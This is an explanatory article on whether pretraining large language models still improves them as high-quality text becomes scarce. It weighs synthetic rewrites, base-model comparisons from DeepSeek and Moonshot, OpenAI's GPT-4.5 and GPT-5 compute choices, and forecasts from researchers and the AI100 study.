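The team had a language model restate factual documents in different styles and from different points of view. Long rewrites tend to lose details, so the team split documents into segments, had the model rewrite these in order with its earlier output as context, and joined the results. The team also compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source. For mathematics, it turned documents into something like a student's study notes and translated good material from other languages into English.

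Moonshot tested the rewrites of factual text by training an early version of Kimi K2 further in three ways and measuring the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.9% |

Training on ten different rewrites scored 5.2 percentage points higher than training on the originals ten times. Training on a single rewrite ten times produced 3.6 of those points, so most of the gain didn't come from variety. The rewrites may have stated facts more directly, in a form closer to a short question, or the model that wrote them may have added knowledge. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, and it covers only factual recall.

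In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice, though it had tested rewriting ten times. The report lists invented facts and working at a larger scale as open problems. It doesn't give the share of rewrites in the 15.5 trillion tokens, or an estimate of how much worse the finished model would have been without them.

The Allen Institute for AI relied more on selection and repetition for Olmo 3, using the best web pages up to seven times and leaving out the weakest. Anyone can download the training data, so researchers can check those figures, which is impossible for nearly every other model in the table.

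### Gains in models without reward training

A base model has finished pretraining but has had no reward training, so comparisons of base models are the best published evidence on whether pretraining still helps. DeepSeek tested three of its own base models on the same questions with the same settings.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
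| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3% | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.4% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69.5% | 76.8% | 79.4% |

V4-Flash and V4-Pro trained on almost the same amount of data, but the larger model answered 25 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly. So at this scale, a model with more parameters can still learn much more from a similar amount of text, which helps developers who have run out of text but still have computing power.

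DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a third of V4-Pro's active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion more tokens. It matched or beat V4-Pro on exam questions and programming but remained 13 points behind on factual questions. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to better data, but V4.1-Flash also has a new design and was trained on images, so the extra text may explain only part of it.

DeepSeek also measured the models' loss on its own internal documents, private code and academic papers. V4.1-Flash had the lowest loss in bits per byte on every set. Private documents are a good test because the models can't have memorised them from the web. But V4.1-Flash trained on more recent code, which may resemble DeepSeek's current work more closely, so its loss could be lower simply because it has seen newer text.

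### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the closed frontier

Outsiders cannot make such comparisons for the leading American models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the frontier laboratories have stopped reporting parameter counts, although researchers can still estimate training compute independently. The laboratories also don't disclose how many tokens they use, how many passes they make over the data, how much of the text is synthetic, or how they divide compute between pretraining and reward training.

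OpenAI came closest to a public test of larger pretraining with GPT-4.5, its largest model when it was released in February 2025. The model did not reason at length before answering, so its results show what a bigger pretraining run achieved more directly than a reasoning model's would. In OpenAI's own tests, it answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for the older GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

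GPT-4.5 clearly still benefited from larger pretraining. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3% on the same competition. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens sent to GPT-4.5, 30 times the price for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service in July 2025. Reward training was a far cheaper way to improve performance in mathematics, though GPT-4.5 kept an advantage in factual knowledge. OpenAI never published the size of the model or its dataset, so nobody outside the company can compare the gain with what a scaling law predicts.

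In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that data had become the limit in some respects with GPT-4.5. His colleague Daniel Selsam said the main advance needed for a much larger run was learning more from the same data. These remarks deserve more weight than most company statements because they describe a difficulty and don't promote the product.

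OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated the next month that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI reasoned that reward training had become a cheaper way to improve models, and that OpenAI could scale it up faster on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

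On that explanation, GPT-5 is evidence about how the returns from pretraining and reward training compared at the time. It does not show that further pretraining had stopped working or that OpenAI had run out of text. But a shortage of text would also make a company prefer reward training, so the choice fits both explanations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing a parameter or token count that would settle the question.

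Companies' reports are more trustworthy when outsiders can check them. Parameter counts are easy to verify once a company releases the weights. Token counts are harder to verify, but a developer has little reason to invent one, and a false figure would have to be consistent with the published compute and training schedule. The most careful accounts break the token total down. For each source, including those left out, an appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw tokens, passes and resulting total. It describes the counts as approximate because they may come from different tokenizers. General claims that a new model owes its success to pretraining are much weaker evidence, since companies make them while selling the model and raising money for larger ones.

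### Why the capability index cannot settle the question

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

Crediting pretraining with 6 points a year and reward training with the other 8 would be right only if the two worked independently. For example, better pretraining alone might raise a model's score by 4 points, reward training alone by 6, and both together by 14, because a stronger base model succeeds at more tasks and so learns more from rewards. Pretraining's contribution would then be 4 points if it were added first and 8 if it were added last. Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reward training,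 which suggests that the two do interact.

The comparison group has also changed. Once reasoning models did better on most tests, developers had less reason to release their strongest base models except as reasoning models, so the slower line may leave out the best recent pretraining. There may also be an opposite bias: companies can train ordinary models on solutions written by reasoning models, so some of the 6 points may come indirectly from reward training.

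Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer because they first write out long chains of reasoning. Part of the 14 points comes from this extra compute. Better data and model designs also contribute, and the index doesn't separate their effects from those of larger training runs.

Some experiments isolate either pretraining or reward training. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied only reward training to the base version of V3, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write much longer answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reward training from that of using more compute to answer. The comparison of V4-Flash with V4-Pro isolates pretraining, because neither base model had any reward training. A company could separate the two causes for a frontier model by applying the same reward training to several base models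 of different sizes, but none has published results from such an experiment.

### Public positions on the end of pretraining

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress. Progress has not stalled in the three years since. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily, and the largest published dataset has grown more than tenfold, though this one outcome can't show whether his estimate was right. Amodei was also referring to progress in general, and gains from reward training may have hidden a slowdown in gains from pretraining.

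The best-known statement on the other side came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while the supply of data does not, as there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel and expected progress to come from agents, synthetic data and more computation when models answer.

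Sutskever correctly predicted where much of the progress would come from. Reasoning models and agents became the main products of the following two years, and many developers began using synthetic text on a large scale. Pretraining has not ended, though, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on three times as many tokens as V3, which it released in the same month as Sutskever's talk. But he gave no date for the end of pretraining, and training on repeated, rewritten and partly visual material is arguably no longer pretraining as people knew it in 2024.

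Opinions in the field were divided even then. Nicola Jones collected several in *The AI Revolution Is Running Out of Data*, a Nature feature published the same month. Shayne Longpre, who audits AI datasets, strongly suspected the shortage had already begun to cause problems. Villalobos doubted anyone at the large companies was panicking. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company used public data, private data from partners, synthetic data and material from people it hired. Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, thought models were probably close to the point where they could improve by thinking instead of reading more.

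Zou's view fits the success of reasoning models, but developers have acted as though more pretraining text is still useful. Most of those that publish figures chose to train on much more than 15 trillion tokens, though they could have kept their datasets at that size and put the saved compute into reward training.

Elon Musk made a stronger claim in January 2025, TRT World reported. He said that AI companies had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" for training during the previous year, and that synthetic data was the only way to add more. The largest published datasets of 2024 had 15 to 18 trillion tokens, far short of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the indexed web, even allowing for repeats and synthetic text in later datasets. Musk's claim is more plausible for the best text, such as books and scientific papers, than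 for text as a whole.

Musk also pointed out that it is hard for a model to verify its own synthetic answers. The systems that check rewrites against their sources only partly solve this problem.

Developers who think pretraining still improves models became more vocal in late 2025. When Google released Gemini 3 in November, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. He said the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that pretraining still had plenty of room for improvement and rejected the idea that scaling had stopped working. In February 2026 Amodei said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that reward training now improved with scale in a similar way.

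None of the three published the measurements behind these claims. Google could support its claim by releasing the loss of the two Gemini base models on the same new text, and the compute and tokens used to train each. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a large gain from pretraining came from a bigger model, better-chosen data or a more efficient design, and only some of these could keep producing gains after the supply of human text ran out.

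DeepSeek's position is easier to check because the company acted on it. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model's world knowledge lagged behind that of the leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and that it planned to close the gap with more pretraining. It then trained V4-Pro on more than twice as many tokens as V3, using about three times as much compute by the 6*ND* rule. DeepSeek made this choice even though it had limited access to chips and could have put more of them into reward training. Its later results support the decision, although they come from its own tests.

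Sutskever refined his view in a November 2025 interview. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that research ideas would now matter more again. He doubted that making current systems 100 times larger would transform them. No company has yet published a test at that scale that would show whether he is right.

The most recent assessment comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts for a report every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main conclusions of the edition published on 10 November 2026. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now meeting limits in data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and more computation per answer. According to *Stanford's 100-year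 AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel believes that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much, and it expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

It is too early to compare this forecast with later events, but the evidence up to November 2026 supports part of it. Poolside's trouble with repetition and Paino's remarks about GPT-4.5 show that good data was already scarce for some purposes. There is weaker evidence of a limit on compute. Epoch AI reports that training compute grew fivefold a year, which shows no sign of a limit, but this is a six-year average and would be slow to reveal a recent slowdown.

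The expectation that models would get smaller has held only for the number of parameters used per token. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, about a quarter as many.
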